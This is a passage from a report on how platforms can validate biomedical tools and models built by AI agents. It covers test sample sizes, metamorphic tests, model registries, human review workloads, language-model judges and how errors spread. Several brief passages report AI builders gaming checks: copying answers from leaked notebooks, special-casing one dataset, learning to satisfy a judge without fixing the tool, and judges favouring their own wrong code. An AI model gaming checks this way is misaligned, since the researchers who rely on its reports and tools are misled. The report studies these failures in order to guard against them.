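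These scores come from a 2024 model and are a poor guide to what current agents can do. KatherLab's *ToolArena*, from the same laboratory, uses a similar design and supplies a reference implementation with each task. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark for general software, with 508 tools and 9,441 unit tests. When GPT-5.1 wrote tools in a single pass, 75.9% of its servers started and kept responding, but only 28.1% of the tools passed the unit tests, and 16.1% passed under stricter rules. Some failures probably came from the interface rather than the calculation, because the model also had to guess what inputs each tool should take.

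### How little a few cases prove

Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer on a proportion p of all the inputs that callers might send. If a tester draws n of those inputs at random, the chance that the tool gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases, all correct | Error rate could still be |
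|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A tool that is wrong 18% of the time would pass 15 random cases without a failure about one time in 20. Even a tool with a 1% error rate could return many wrong results in a busy library, and a platform would need about 300 cases to rule out a higher error rate.

The AlphaGenome trial had 30 questions, 15 of each kind, but these limits don't strictly apply because the researchers chose the questions by hand. Hand-picked cases tend to have tidy inputs and clear answers, so the error rate on real requests could be higher than these limits suggest. The questions also tested the agent and its tools together, and the total doesn't show how many questions tested each of the 22 tools. The same caution applies to ToolMaker's 80% success rate. Even if its 15 tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 96%.

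Choosing cases by hand is still a good way to find errors. A tool with the fraction upside down is wrong on every gene that changed, so one good case is enough to catch it. A tool that fails only when a sample has missing values might pass 50 random cases, but a tester who thinks of missing values can catch it with one. A platform could keep two sets of cases, one aimed at likely faults and one drawn at random from real requests to estimate the error rate. The second set takes much more work because someone has to find the correct answer for each request.

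### Testing without a known answer

Often nobody knows the right answer for a new dataset, but a tester may still know how the answer should change when the input changes. A metamorphic test runs the tool twice, on an input and on an altered copy, and checks the relation between the two results. The best-known relation for the log fold change is that swapping the two groups must flip the sign. As noted earlier, the tool with the upside-down fraction passes this test. Other relations catch different faults:

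| Change to the input | What should happen | A fault this catches |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the group labels | Every log fold change switches sign | The tool ignores the labels |
| Shuffle the columns, keeping each label with its sample | Nothing changes | The tool assumes that the untreated samples come first |
| Double one gene's counts in the treated samples only | Its log₂ fold change rises by about 1 | The fraction is upside down, so the value falls by about 1 |
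| Enter every cell twice, with no new patients | The p-values stay about the same | The tool treats cells from one patient as independent |

The third relation catches the reversal because it requires more activity in the treated cells to give a higher value. The fourth is especially useful because it exposes the wrong statistical method from the first section.

Metamorphic tests take little work because software can apply each relation to hundreds of datasets without an expert to supply answers. But they can't replace reference cases. A tool that used natural logarithms would pass the first two tests. In the third, its value would rise by 0.69 instead of 1, which might fall within a loose tolerance. A tool that added the same constant to every p-value could pass all four.

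### Reference answers that are leaked or wrong

A match is less convincing if the builder had access to the answer. In the AlphaGenome trial, Miao and colleagues had to tell the Claude Code agent not to take answers from tutorial notebooks that still contained their results. Language models may also have memorized well-known results during training, and the airway dataset is a popular teaching example. A builder that gets −2.63 instead of the known +2.63 might fix the fraction, or it might add a special case that corrects only this dataset.

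A platform can keep private variants of its public cases so that builders cannot have memorised the answers. For example, it could rename the genes, shuffle the samples and double the treated counts for *CRISPLD2*, so that the expected value becomes about +3.63. Metamorphic relations like these let the platform make many cases from one published result.

The reference can also be wrong, as in the silver calculation in Test-Time Tool Evolution, where the answer key was off by a factor of eight. The AlphaGenome questions may contain a subtler error. One of the new questions is about neuronal stem cells but gives the code CL:0000100, which a tutorial question uses for motor neurons. An agent that used the name and one that used the code could give different answers, and only one would match the key. Published code also has errors, and a system like Paper2Agent would reproduce them because its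 tests treat the original output as correct.

When a candidate tool disagrees with a reference case, the platform should check both the tool and the reference before sending the tool back. Yang and colleagues do something similar with hardware. If a device returns an unexpected identity, their system records the deviation and leaves the documented value unchanged for the time being. The record may lead to a review of the datasheet or the part. For a biomedical tool, a third calculation by someone who has seen neither result will often show whether the tool or the reference is wrong.

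## Admitting a trained predictive model

When a tool and a reference give different log fold changes, someone can work out the correct value by hand. This doesn't work for a model that predicts whether a molecule will kill the malaria parasite, because people train such models when they have no formula for the answer. The builder adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a set of known examples, and hopes that it will also do well on new ones.

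A platform can reject a function that calculates something from a formula after one clear failure, but even a good predictive model gets some inputs wrong, so the platform has to decide how often a model may be wrong, and on what data. Suppose an agent trains a model that recognises 90% of active molecules and 90% of inactive ones. On a test set with 500 of each, it labels 500 molecules active, and 450 of them (90%) really are. A chemist then runs it on 10,000 molecules, of which 100 are active. The model flags 90 of those and 990 inactive ones, so only 8% of the flagged molecules are active, far below the 90% that the test result might lead the chemist to expect. The model may still save the chemist a lot of laboratory work.

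### Two different checks

A reproduction check compares the packaged model's output with the output its maker got from the same input. It can catch missing weights, the wrong software version or a mistake in preparing the data. An adequacy check compares the model's predictions with measured results on data like the user's, to see whether the predictions are good enough for the stated use. A model that gave every molecule the same score would pass the reproduction check but fail the adequacy check.

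Three established registries mostly automate the reproduction check. Kipoi holds genomics models, the BioImage Model Zoo holds models that analyse microscope images, and the Ersilia Model Hub holds models that take chemical compounds as input.

| | Kipoi | BioImage Model Zoo | Ersilia Model Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required examples | Test data and expected predictions | An example input and its output | Three molecules and the model's outputs |
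| Automatic checks | Clean installation, full run from raw data, match with expected predictions | File format, match with stored output, compatibility with partner software | Files, output format, agreement between runs, empty outputs, speed |
| Human review | Criteria unclear | A reviewer accepts the draft or requests changes | Maintainers approve the proposal and the code; a community member reviews the result |
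| Repeat tests | Every night | After upload, on no stated schedule | At every code change; some models every week |
| Still in force? | Unclear since 2024 | Yes, after a redesign | Yes, according to its documentation |

In 2019, Kipoi tested each submission by installing it in a new environment, running the whole pipeline and checking that the predictions matched the expected ones. It repeated the tests every night for all 20 of its model groups, which contained 2,073 models. Running the whole pipeline matters because many errors arise before the data reach the model. A genomic model usually needs each DNA letter as a row of four numbers, with a 1 in the column for that letter. If the code swapped the columns for C and G, the model would still return a plausible prediction, and only a test that starts from the raw DNA could catch the error.

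It is unclear whether the nightly tests still run. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows a change to Kipoi's model collection in July 2024, but it last checked the collection that August.

### What a pass means in the BioImage Model Zoo

Each package in the Zoo contains the trained model, an example image, the output for that image and a description file, according to the Galaxy Project's *Contribute to the BioImage.IO models*. The Zoo's software tests these packages during and after upload, as *Compatibility with bioimage.io resources* explains, and publishes the results.

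The *Core Compatibility Report* for a model nicknamed ambitious-kangaroo records a pass, with every output value within a tolerance of 0.001. The report for another model, zealous-snail, lists 7,494 of 3,932,160 values (0.19%) as outside the allowed range. The largest relative difference was about 2%, where the model returned 0.288 instead of 0.294. If these values are probabilities and the user counts anything above 0.5 as a cell, that difference does not affect the classification. A model can therefore fail the reproduction check and still be usable, though someone should find out why the outputs differed.

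In 2022, the Zoo's human reviewers followed a checklist, *Manage new model contributions*, which required documentation of the training data and of how to validate the results. AI4Life's *Release of the New BioImage Model Zoo Website* describes the redesign that added instant testing during upload and an online review interface. The Zoo's current reviewer instructions, in *collection*, specify who can accept a draft or request changes but include no scientific criteria.

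The automatic test checks the documentation for a validation section, but a model can pass without one. The *Core Compatibility Report* for polite-pig shows a pass with a warning that the section is missing. The file format, *v0_5*, supplies default text about biases and risks, including the risk of wrongly assuming that a model works under new experimental conditions. This default text is sensible, but it is the same for every model whose maker leaves it unchanged, and the field for the model's own limitations is optional.

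### What Ersilia leaves to the published paper

Contributors to Ersilia supply the weights, fixed software versions and example files listed in its *Model contribution*. According to its *CI/CD workflows*, Ersilia runs a "shallow" test when someone submits the code and again when a maintainer merges it, then a "deep" test on the finished package.

According to Ersilia's *Test command*, the shallow test checks that repeated runs agree, that the model gives the same output through Ersilia as when run directly, and that most outputs are not empty. A model that returned nothing for 40% of molecules could pass. The deep test adds only a measurement of speed, and neither test compares predictions with laboratory results.

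The example outputs come from the packaged model. In Ersilia's *Model incorporation workflow*, a contributor changes the original code so that it finds its weights and saves its results, then runs the adapted version to produce the example file. If the contributor introduces an error while adapting the code, the example file will contain it. Ersilia tells contributors to run the original code first so they can compare the two versions by hand, but its list of automatic tests includes no such comparison.

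Ersilia relies largely on the scientific literature for evidence of adequacy. It asks for a link to the original publication and advises contributors to read how the authors validated the model. Its worked example is a score for how hard a molecule is to make, which the authors had compared with chemists' judgements of 40 molecules. A model that an agent has just trained, like the one STELLA built for its study of chemotherapy resistance, has no such paper, so someone has to produce the evidence of its adequacy before admission.

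Ersilia tests a subset of its admitted models every Monday. According to Ersilia's *Model Hub maintenance*, the team assigns each failing model to one person and aims to resolve problems within a week.

### A mouse-embryo model on kidney tissue

Testing a model on new data takes more work than rerunning an example, because someone has to find suitable data with known answers. The Zoo has a separate service for this, which runs its models on many public image collections so that scientists can look for data similar to their own (Zulueta-Coarasa, *The AI4Life Model Evaluation Platform*). The service's catalogue at EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, *Model Evaluation Platform alpha*, lists 15 models.

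One of them, 3D UNet Mouse Embryo Fixed, finds cell nuclei in three-dimensional images. Its maker trained it on preserved mouse embryos, and EMBL-EBI reports its scores on other material. Precision is the share of the marked volume that is actually nucleus, and recall is the share of the actual nucleus volume that the model marked. The last column divides recall by precision to get the ratio of marked volume to true volume.

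| Images | Precision | Recall | Marked volume as a share of true volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fluorescence images | 1.000 | 0.376 | 38% |
| Human kidney cortex | 0.778 | 0.171 | 22% |
| Rat kidney, chemically cleared | 0.751 | 0.024 | 3% |

On the rat kidney, the model missed almost 98% of the nuclear material. A reproduction check cannot detect this failure because it runs the model only on the maker's own example. The model could match its stored output exactly and still be useless to someone who studies rat kidneys.

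The user might not notice either, because about three quarters of what the model marks in the rat kidney is correct, so a quick look at the marked nuclei would be fairly reassuring. If nuclei filled the same share of both kidney samples and an agent used the model to compare them, the agent would report about seven times as much nuclear volume in the human sample, with no error message.

These scores seem to come from only about ten image slices per dataset, so they are rough. Rescaling the images or retraining the model might also improve them a good deal. The scores also don't show that the model is bad at its original job. A platform could reasonably admit it for preserved mouse embryos, provided that it tells other callers the model is not meant for their tissue.

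### A minimum admission record

No single check above covers everything a caller needs to know about an agent-trained model. EMBL-EBI's *BioAIrepo*, a pilot repository for life-science models, includes links to the data used for building, testing and validating each model, and points to DOME, a community standard for reporting machine learning. A platform could make the following record a condition of admission:

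| Part | What the record contains | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights and code | The exact files with a hash of each, software versions, and the code that prepares the input | Someone changed the model after approval |
| Data and split | Where the data came from, and which examples the builder used for training, tuning and testing | Related examples appear in both training and test data |
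| Independent test set | Results on labelled data that the builder did not choose or see, with the number of cases | The builder chose a model that happened to suit its own test |
| Simple baseline | The result of an easy method on the same test set | The model adds nothing |
| Intended inputs | Species, tissue, instrument, range of values, and the meaning of the output | A caller uses the model for the wrong job |
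| Behaviour outside that range | What the model returned for deliberately unsuitable inputs | The model gives confident answers to meaningless questions |

The way the builder splits the data can make a weak model look strong. If the builder divides 3,000 cells from six patients at random, the training data will include cells from the same patient as nearly every test cell. The model can then score well by learning what each patient's cells look like, which won't help with a seventh patient. The builder should instead set aside all the cells from some patients for the test.

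Even with a good split, a builder who tests many versions on the same test set and reports the best score will tend to overstate the model's accuracy. An agent can easily train dozens of versions overnight. Suppose it trains 50, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 100 cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so if the versions make independent errors, the best score will average about 80%. Versions trained on the same data usually share errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The platform can avoid this inflation by holding its own test set and running only the final version on it.

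Comparing a model with a baseline can reveal a poor measure as well as a poor model. In the chemist's collection of 10,000 molecules, a program that calls every molecule inactive is right 99% of the time but finds no active molecules. The trained model is right 90% of the time and finds 90 of the 100 active molecules. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for this use, and the platform should score the model on how many active molecules it finds for a given number of laboratory tests.

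The description of a model's intended inputs needs enough detail for a caller to recognise a mismatch. Ersilia's *Model template* has a useful "Interpretation" field for this. For a malaria model, this field is meant to hold the experimental settings, such as the parasite strain and incubation time, and the cut-off between active and inactive.

Software can enforce some of these limits. The mouse-embryo model's description gives the size of one image point as 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 micrometre, so a tool could compare that with the size stored in the caller's file. The tool cannot reliably distinguish a rat kidney from a mouse embryo, but it can require the caller to state the tissue and reject untested tissues. The platform should then submit unsuitable images to see whether the tool rejects them, gives a warning or returns a prediction as usual.

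### Models on someone else's server

A platform cannot freeze a model's weights if it never receives them. Gao and colleagues explain that a contributor to ToolUniverse can add a remote model by registering the address of an MCP server. This suits models that need special hardware or that their owners want to keep private.

The owner can later retrain the model without changing its address, name or description. The platform's test results then apply only to the old model, and callers cannot tell that it has been replaced. ToolUniverse's loader also registers every tool on the server, so a platform that has tested one model must avoid admitting the others with it.

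A hash can show whether a downloaded model has changed since it was admitted. The BioImage format can store one for each file, and its software raises an error if the file no longer matches. For a remote model, the platform can save a set of inputs and outputs on the day of admission, then send the same inputs again later and compare the outputs. These inputs don't need known correct answers, so the platform can use many of them. If an update alters 1% of predictions, a test with 10 randomly chosen inputs would detect the change about 10% of the time, and a test with 500 would detect it more than 99% of the time. The comparison needs a small tolerance for rounding.

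A change may well improve the model, but the platform can't assume so and has to repeat the adequacy check. Callers also need to know about the change, because it may be wrong to combine results from the old and new versions in one analysis. The model's owner can return a version number with every prediction for callers to save with their results. Ersilia labels models that query an external server as "Online", so callers at least know that the model may change. If others must be able to repeat the work years later, a platform could reasonably admit only models whose weights it holds.

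## Review by human experts

The checks described so far compare a tool's output with an expected answer, a published result or measured data. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether the tool answers the question its callers will have in mind.

### What an expert can judge

One of ToolUniverse's tools for clinical trials shows the kind of judgement involved. Gao and colleagues ran it on data from a trial of the tuberculosis vaccine BCG in healthcare workers. The tool merges a table of participants with a table of adverse events, takes each participant's most severe event, and compares the trial's two groups. It returned an odds ratio of 1.53, which means vaccinated participants had higher odds of a more severe grade.

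An automatic test could confirm this arithmetic. An expert would also notice that the merge keeps only the 791 participants with at least one recorded event. To see why that matters, take an invented trial with 100 people in each group:

| | Any event | Severe event | Severe, among people with events | Severe, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Unvaccinated | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5% |

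The tool drops everyone without an adverse event, so its results would suggest that vaccination makes events milder, even though twice as many vaccinated as unvaccinated people had a severe one. The tool is fine for describing the events that occurred, but the phrase "tests whether treatment affects adverse-event severity" would mislead a caller who wants to know the risk of a severe event.

Gao and colleagues say this merge still needs domain judgement, as do the choice of the most severe event as the outcome and the direction of the odds ratio. The same result gives an odds ratio of 1.53 or 0.65, depending on which group is the baseline. A caller who sees only 0.65 could conclude that the vaccine protects against severe events.

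Experts can also spot defaults and units that make no sense. A geneticist would see that the AlphaGenome tool described earlier should not have a default variant. A pharmacologist who sees a drug concentration of 5 would ask whether that means nanomolar or micromolar, a thousandfold difference.

### Code, traces or a report

What a reviewer notices depends on what the platform provides.

| Material | What it shows | What it can hide |
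|---|---|---|
| Code | The formula, the defaults, and steps the description leaves out, such as rows the tool drops | Behaviour on real data, errors in other packages, anything on a remote server |
| Traces of inputs and outputs | Whether results look right to someone who knows the data | Inputs nobody tried, and plausible results from a wrong method |
| Verification report | What somebody checked, what failed and what nobody checked | Requirements nobody wrote down, and the verifier's own mistakes |

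A reviewer could easily miss the inverted log fold change in the code, because it is a single line in a long script, but would see it immediately in a trace on the airway data. The tool that treats 3,000 cells from six patients as independent produces a plausible-looking list of genes, so a reviewer is more likely to find that error by reading the code, which shows what the tool counted. A report would expose either error only if somebody had listed the direction of the comparison, or the unit of observation, as something to verify.

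Reports do have an advantage when there is a lot of code. Sion and April, who proposed the verification report described earlier, expect the amount a person must read to grow with the number of requirements and risks, not with program size. They leave out an overall trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number. That seems right, since a reviewer who sees "9 out of 10" has little reason to read on. But their experiment did not include these reports, so it can't show whether reviewers decide better with them.

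A reviewer with an hour could first read the report, then run the tool on a dataset they know well, and finally read only the code that selects the data and applies the method.

### How scientific communities review software

Bioconductor, a collection of R packages for genomics, runs automatic checks before a person reads a submission. A package must build and pass two sets of checks without errors or warnings. Contributors can now run the same checks on their own copy first, according to Bioconductor's *New Package Submission Process* (2026).

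A volunteer then reviews the package. According to Bioconductor's *Review Expectations*, a review takes 30 to 90 minutes on average, and each reviewer receives one package every week or two, with a limit of three weeks to complete the review. The whole process typically takes two to six weeks.

Bioconductor assigns packages to reviewers at random and tells them not to return one for lack of expertise in its field. Reviewers may ask an expert for extra comments, but their job is to judge ease of use, documentation, code quality and how well the package works with others. Its *Package Review Checklist* has dozens of items, some as minor as writing TRUE instead of T, but none covers whether the statistical method suits the problem. Under one item, function arguments should have defaults. This is usually convenient, but it would be a mistake for an argument that gives the position of a DNA variant.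 Acceptance is therefore good evidence that a package is well built, but weaker evidence that its method is right.

rOpenSci, which reviews R packages from many sciences, also starts with an automatic report. An editor looks at the submission within five business days and assigns one to three reviewers, who have three weeks. rOpenSci's *Guide for Reviewers* encourages them to work through a problem of their own with the package, because they may find uses the author didn't think of. For agent-made tools this is probably the most valuable item in either set of guidelines, since the reviewer brings an input the builder never saw. It also takes time. When rOpenSci (2016) asked its reviewers how long a review took, the answers ranged from 1 to 10 hours, with an average of 4.

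Bioconductor, nf-core and SciPy accept AI-written code, but they want a person to take responsibility for it. Bioconductor's *AI policy and Third Party Code* requires contributors to disclose any substantial AI-generated part and holds them responsible for it. nf-core, a community that builds analysis pipelines, asks contributors to review and understand all generated code before submitting it, and to keep changes small. SciPy's *AI Policy* also requires contributors to be able to explain their code and bars them from using AI to write the description submitted with it. This is sensible because an agent can write a polished explanation of wrong code as easily as of correct code.

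The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) used to look for about three months of developer time as a sign of serious work. Smith (2026) explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that AI can now produce the same code in days or hours. The journal therefore looks for design reasoning and use in research. It also wants at least six months of public history from projects that began in private, so a tool that an agent has just written would not qualify.

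rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) raises a more awkward problem for tool platforms. Its reviewers are volunteers, and rOpenSci does not want them to become a service that validates largely AI-generated software. Editors may now consider whether a package contains enough human work to be worth reviewing. But validating AI-generated software is exactly what a tool platform needs its experts to do, so it may have to pay them. It could also require the user who asked for the tool to explain its assumptions and answer the reviewer's questions, since there may be no human author.

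### What happens when code arrives faster

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

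| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, but He and colleagues point to a warning from older research on automation that people rely too heavily on machines when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

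He and colleagues compared changes made at this company by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. However, all changes received less review because there were so many of them.

Human review has declined similarly in other projects, but there AI-assisted changes receive less of it than other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. The share of pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?*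 (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying for shared libraries, where many contributors are strangers.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise with AI use. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but total output per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

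The revert rate does not measure correctness, though. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. If a company shipped the inverted log fold change, its revert rate would not rise until a biologist complained. He and colleagues likewise say that reverts do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain, and that their study cannot rule out such problems.

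### How many faults reviewers catch

These studies count reviews, comments and reverts, not the faults that reviewers missed. A platform can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by slipping tools with seeded faults into the queue. It can also have two people review the same tool separately, as Bioconductor does when it trains new reviewers. Suppose one finds 6 faults, the other finds 5, and 3 are on both lists. If they search independently, then:

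estimated total = 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

The first reviewer found 6 faults, including 3 of the 5 that the second reviewer found. If the first reviewer caught about 60% of all the faults, there were about 10 in total. The pair found 8 different faults, so about two probably remain. The true number may be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

### A review queue in numbers

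Suppose a platform receives 40 candidate tools a week and has 12 experts who each give it two hours a week. It admits nothing without a review. The length of a review then decides whether the queue is stable:

| Time per review | Reviews per week | Queue after 26 weeks | Wait for a tool submitted then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (Bioconductor's lower figure) | 48 | No lasting queue | Short |
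| 1 hour | 24 | 416 tools | 17 weeks |
| 4 hours (rOpenSci's 2016 average) | 6 | 884 tools | Nearly 3 years |

Even half-hour reviews can't keep up with submissions if the platform grows as He and colleagues' company did. With 3.1 times the submissions and 1.5 times the experts, 124 tools arrive each week and the experts can review 72. After another 26 weeks, 1,352 tools are waiting. These figures leave out second reviews of revised tools, so real queues would be longer.

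### Choosing what to review

With one-hour reviews, the platform in this example can review 24 of its 40 weekly tools. To avoid a queue, it has to admit some of the others on automatic checks alone. Picking the 24 at random is fair and gives an unbiased estimate of how many submissions the reviewers would find faulty, but each faulty tool has a 40% chance of not being reviewed.

Experts should first review the tools where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. They should review a new calculation with no reference cases before a connection to a public database, and a tool that many agents will call before one for a rare task. ToolUniverse's four review routes already sort tools partly by risk. A tool wrongly placed in the low-risk group would get little attention, so a platform should still review a random sample of that group.

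The platform could also have a language model judge each tool. The table below uses Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rates from Cuadron and Gupta's study of general software, which were 77% for wrong implementations and 92% for correct ones. The table also assumes that 4 of the 40 tools are wrong, that experts catch 60% of the wrong tools they review, and that 3 of the 4 wrong tools are among the 10 that look riskiest.

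| Policy | Expert hours per week | Wrong tools admitted per week |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review all 40 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Experts review 24 at random | 24 | 2.6 |
| Experts review the 10 riskiest and 14 others at random | 24 | 1.9 |
| Experts review what the judge flags, then others at random | 24 | 2.4 |
| The judge decides alone | 0 | 3.1 |

In this example, selecting tools for review by risk recovers most of what random selection loses, but only because the risk ranking is good. The judge adds little because it flags, on average, fewer than one of the four wrong tools each week. Used alone, it would also reject about three sound tools a week.

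### Should a language model decide?

How well a model judge agrees with people depends a great deal on the question. When Shi and colleagues had a model compare descriptions with code, it agreed with people on 73% to 97% of the tools, depending on the prompts. A model can compare two texts well when it is given both. Opus 5.5 did much worse on a harder task, judging whether code was correct, and its answers were scored against hidden tests rather than expert opinion. Neither experiment measured agreement on whether a scientific method suits its question.

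A platform that measures this for itself should report how many of the experts' rejected tools the judge also rejects, and separately how many sound tools it rejects. The overall agreement rate can mislead, as accuracy did for the chemist's molecules. If experts reject 10% of tools, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, while one with Opus 5.5's rates agrees 85% of the time.

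Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, list AutoSkill and EvoSkill as systems in which a model's verdict is the only check before a skill enters the library. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model can read every tool within minutes and doesn't get tired. If experts are so overloaded that they approve most tools without comment, replacing them with a model may weaken review less than one might expect.

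The case against using a model as the judge is stronger for scientific tools. The GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's study were lenient towards their own wrong code, and Sion and April cite earlier work in which model evaluators favoured their own output. A builder that can resubmit freely may also learn to satisfy the judge without fixing the tool. If one judge decides everything, the kinds of errors it misses affect the whole library, whereas the experts on a panel will at least miss somewhat different ones.

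Software communities mostly use AI to assist human reviewers. The *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* of Fedora, a general software project, lets reviewers use AI but forbids letting it make the sole or final substantive judgement on a contribution. rOpenSci lets reviewers use AI to get an overview of a package, but the review must reflect their own judgement. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, while only 13% used it to choose which pull requests to look at first. 89% reported checking whether the AI's comments were valid.

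A platform could let an automated judge send tools back but not admit them. The judge would return any tool whose description doesn't match its code, with the reason, and the builder could fix it or appeal to a person. Appeals would reveal mistaken returns. Experts would then spend their time on the method, defaults and units, and would regularly review a random sample of the tools the judge had let through.

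## How a wrong tool's errors spread through later workflows

Even if experts reviewed all 40 tools each week in the earlier example, they would still admit an average of 1.6 wrong ones a week. The damage from a wrong tool depends on who uses its output and what they do with it. If a tool inverts the ratio in a log fold change, as in the earlier case, a single wrong sign can lead someone to choose a harmful drug.

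### From a reversed gene list to the wrong drug

In this hypothetical example, an agent is looking for an existing drug that might help with a lung disease. It has gene-activity data from diseased and healthy cells, and it finds the comparison tool in a shared library. It enters the diseased cells as the treated group and the healthy cells as the untreated group. The tool returns one log fold change per gene, each with the wrong sign.

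The agent passes this list to a pathway analysis. A pathway is a set of genes that work together, for instance to produce inflammation. The analysis ranks all genes from the largest rise to the largest fall and checks whether a pathway's genes cluster near one end. Because every sign is wrong, the ranking is reversed. The inflammation pathway's score changes sign but keeps its size, and its p-value stays about the same. The agent concludes that the disease suppresses inflammation, when the disease actually increases it.

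Next comes a search for drugs that reverse the disease pattern. The search tool has a record of how each drug changed gene activity in cells, and it looks for drugs whose effects are the opposite of the disease's. A simple score for this is a correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (the same pattern). The agent wants the lowest score. Take two invented drugs:

| | Score with the true disease pattern | Score with the reversed pattern |
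|---|---|---|
| Drug A, which counteracts the disease pattern | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Drug B, which imitates the disease pattern | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent should choose drug A but chooses drug B. The whole ranking is reversed, so the drugs that imitate the disease most closely are at the top.

Finally, a language model writes the report, explaining that drug B activates a pathway that the disease suppresses. The argument is coherent, and every number in it matches the tables the model received.

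| Step | What it receives | What its input checks can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway analysis | Gene names, log fold changes and p-values | The names exist, the changes are numbers, and the p-values lie between 0 and 1 |
| Drug search | Genes from the strongest pathways, with their log fold changes | The database contains these genes, and some rise while others fall |
| Report | A table of pathways and a ranked list of drugs | Each drug has an identifier and a score between −1 and +1 |

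The reversed list passes all these checks because another experiment could have produced it. The later tools never receive the original counts, so they cannot recalculate the direction. Each could be correct and have passed a strict acceptance test.

Outside knowledge could still expose the error. If doctors already treat the disease with a drug in the database, that drug should rank near the top, but the error would probably put it near the bottom. The agent could check this in seconds, but only if somebody had thought to include that step.

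### How the error reaches other users

The most obvious route is a direct call. Every agent that calls the comparison tool gets the wrong sign, whatever its data.

Other agents may depend on the tool without knowing it. Suppose an agent often runs the chain above and packages it as one new tool, which takes two groups of cells and returns a list of drugs. The new tool's description covers diseases and drugs but may not mention the comparison step. If the builder took the expected drug list from an earlier run of the chain, the new tool passes its tests despite the error.

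Stored results can spread the error even when nobody calls the tool again. An agent may save the tool's gene list in a database, where others find and use it, and the list stays wrong even after someone corrects the tool.

Correcting a tool can also break a workflow that was giving correct results. Suppose someone had also used the reversed comparison tool to make the drug records. The disease pattern and the drug patterns would both have the wrong sign, so the errors would cancel and the search would rank the drugs correctly. After the tool was fixed, new disease patterns would have the right sign but the stored drug records would still have the wrong one, so the search would rank the drugs in reverse order.

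Agents can also copy the error into new tools. Before writing a tool, ToolUniverse's Tool Discoverer looks for similar code, including in ToolUniverse itself. This is sensible because existing tools show how to handle inputs and failures. But if the agent also copies the upside-down fraction, the new tool will have the same error, possibly with no recorded link to the old one. A verifier that compared the two tools would miss the error because they would agree.

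### Long chains and shared tools

Small error rates add up over a long workflow. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and errors occur independently, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The workflow contains an error almost one time in five. For the whole workflow to be right 98% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. These figures are rough because some errors don't affect the final result.

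The next calculation compares 100 studies that each use their own script with 100 studies that all use one shared tool. Each script has a 5% chance of being wrong, and so does the tool. The simplifying assumptions are that a wrong script or tool always gives a wrong result and that the scripts fail independently.

| | Separate scripts | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong studies | 5 | 5 |
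| Chance that none is wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are wrong | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 5% |

The averages are the same, but the shared tool can make every study wrong at once. Engineers call this a common-mode error.

A shared tool also makes agreement between studies weaker evidence. Suppose two studies ask whether a gene's expression rises or falls, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and an error reverses the answer. If each study uses a separate script with an independent 5% chance of error, both are right 90.25% of the time and both are wrong 0.25% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.9025 ÷ 0.905, or 99.7%. If they share a tool with the same 5% chance of error, that chance stays at 95% whether two studies agree or all 100 do.

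Sharing can still be worthwhile because a platform can test one tool far more thoroughly than 100 scientists can test 100 scripts. If better testing cut the tool's chance of being wrong to 1%, the expected number of wrong studies would fall from five to one. Separate scripts are also less independent than assumed in the table if the same few language models write them all.

None of the studies described here traced an error in an agent-made biomedical tool through real users' work. The closest evidence comes from scientific software that people wrote and from agents working on benchmark tasks.

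### Chemistry scripts that depended on file order

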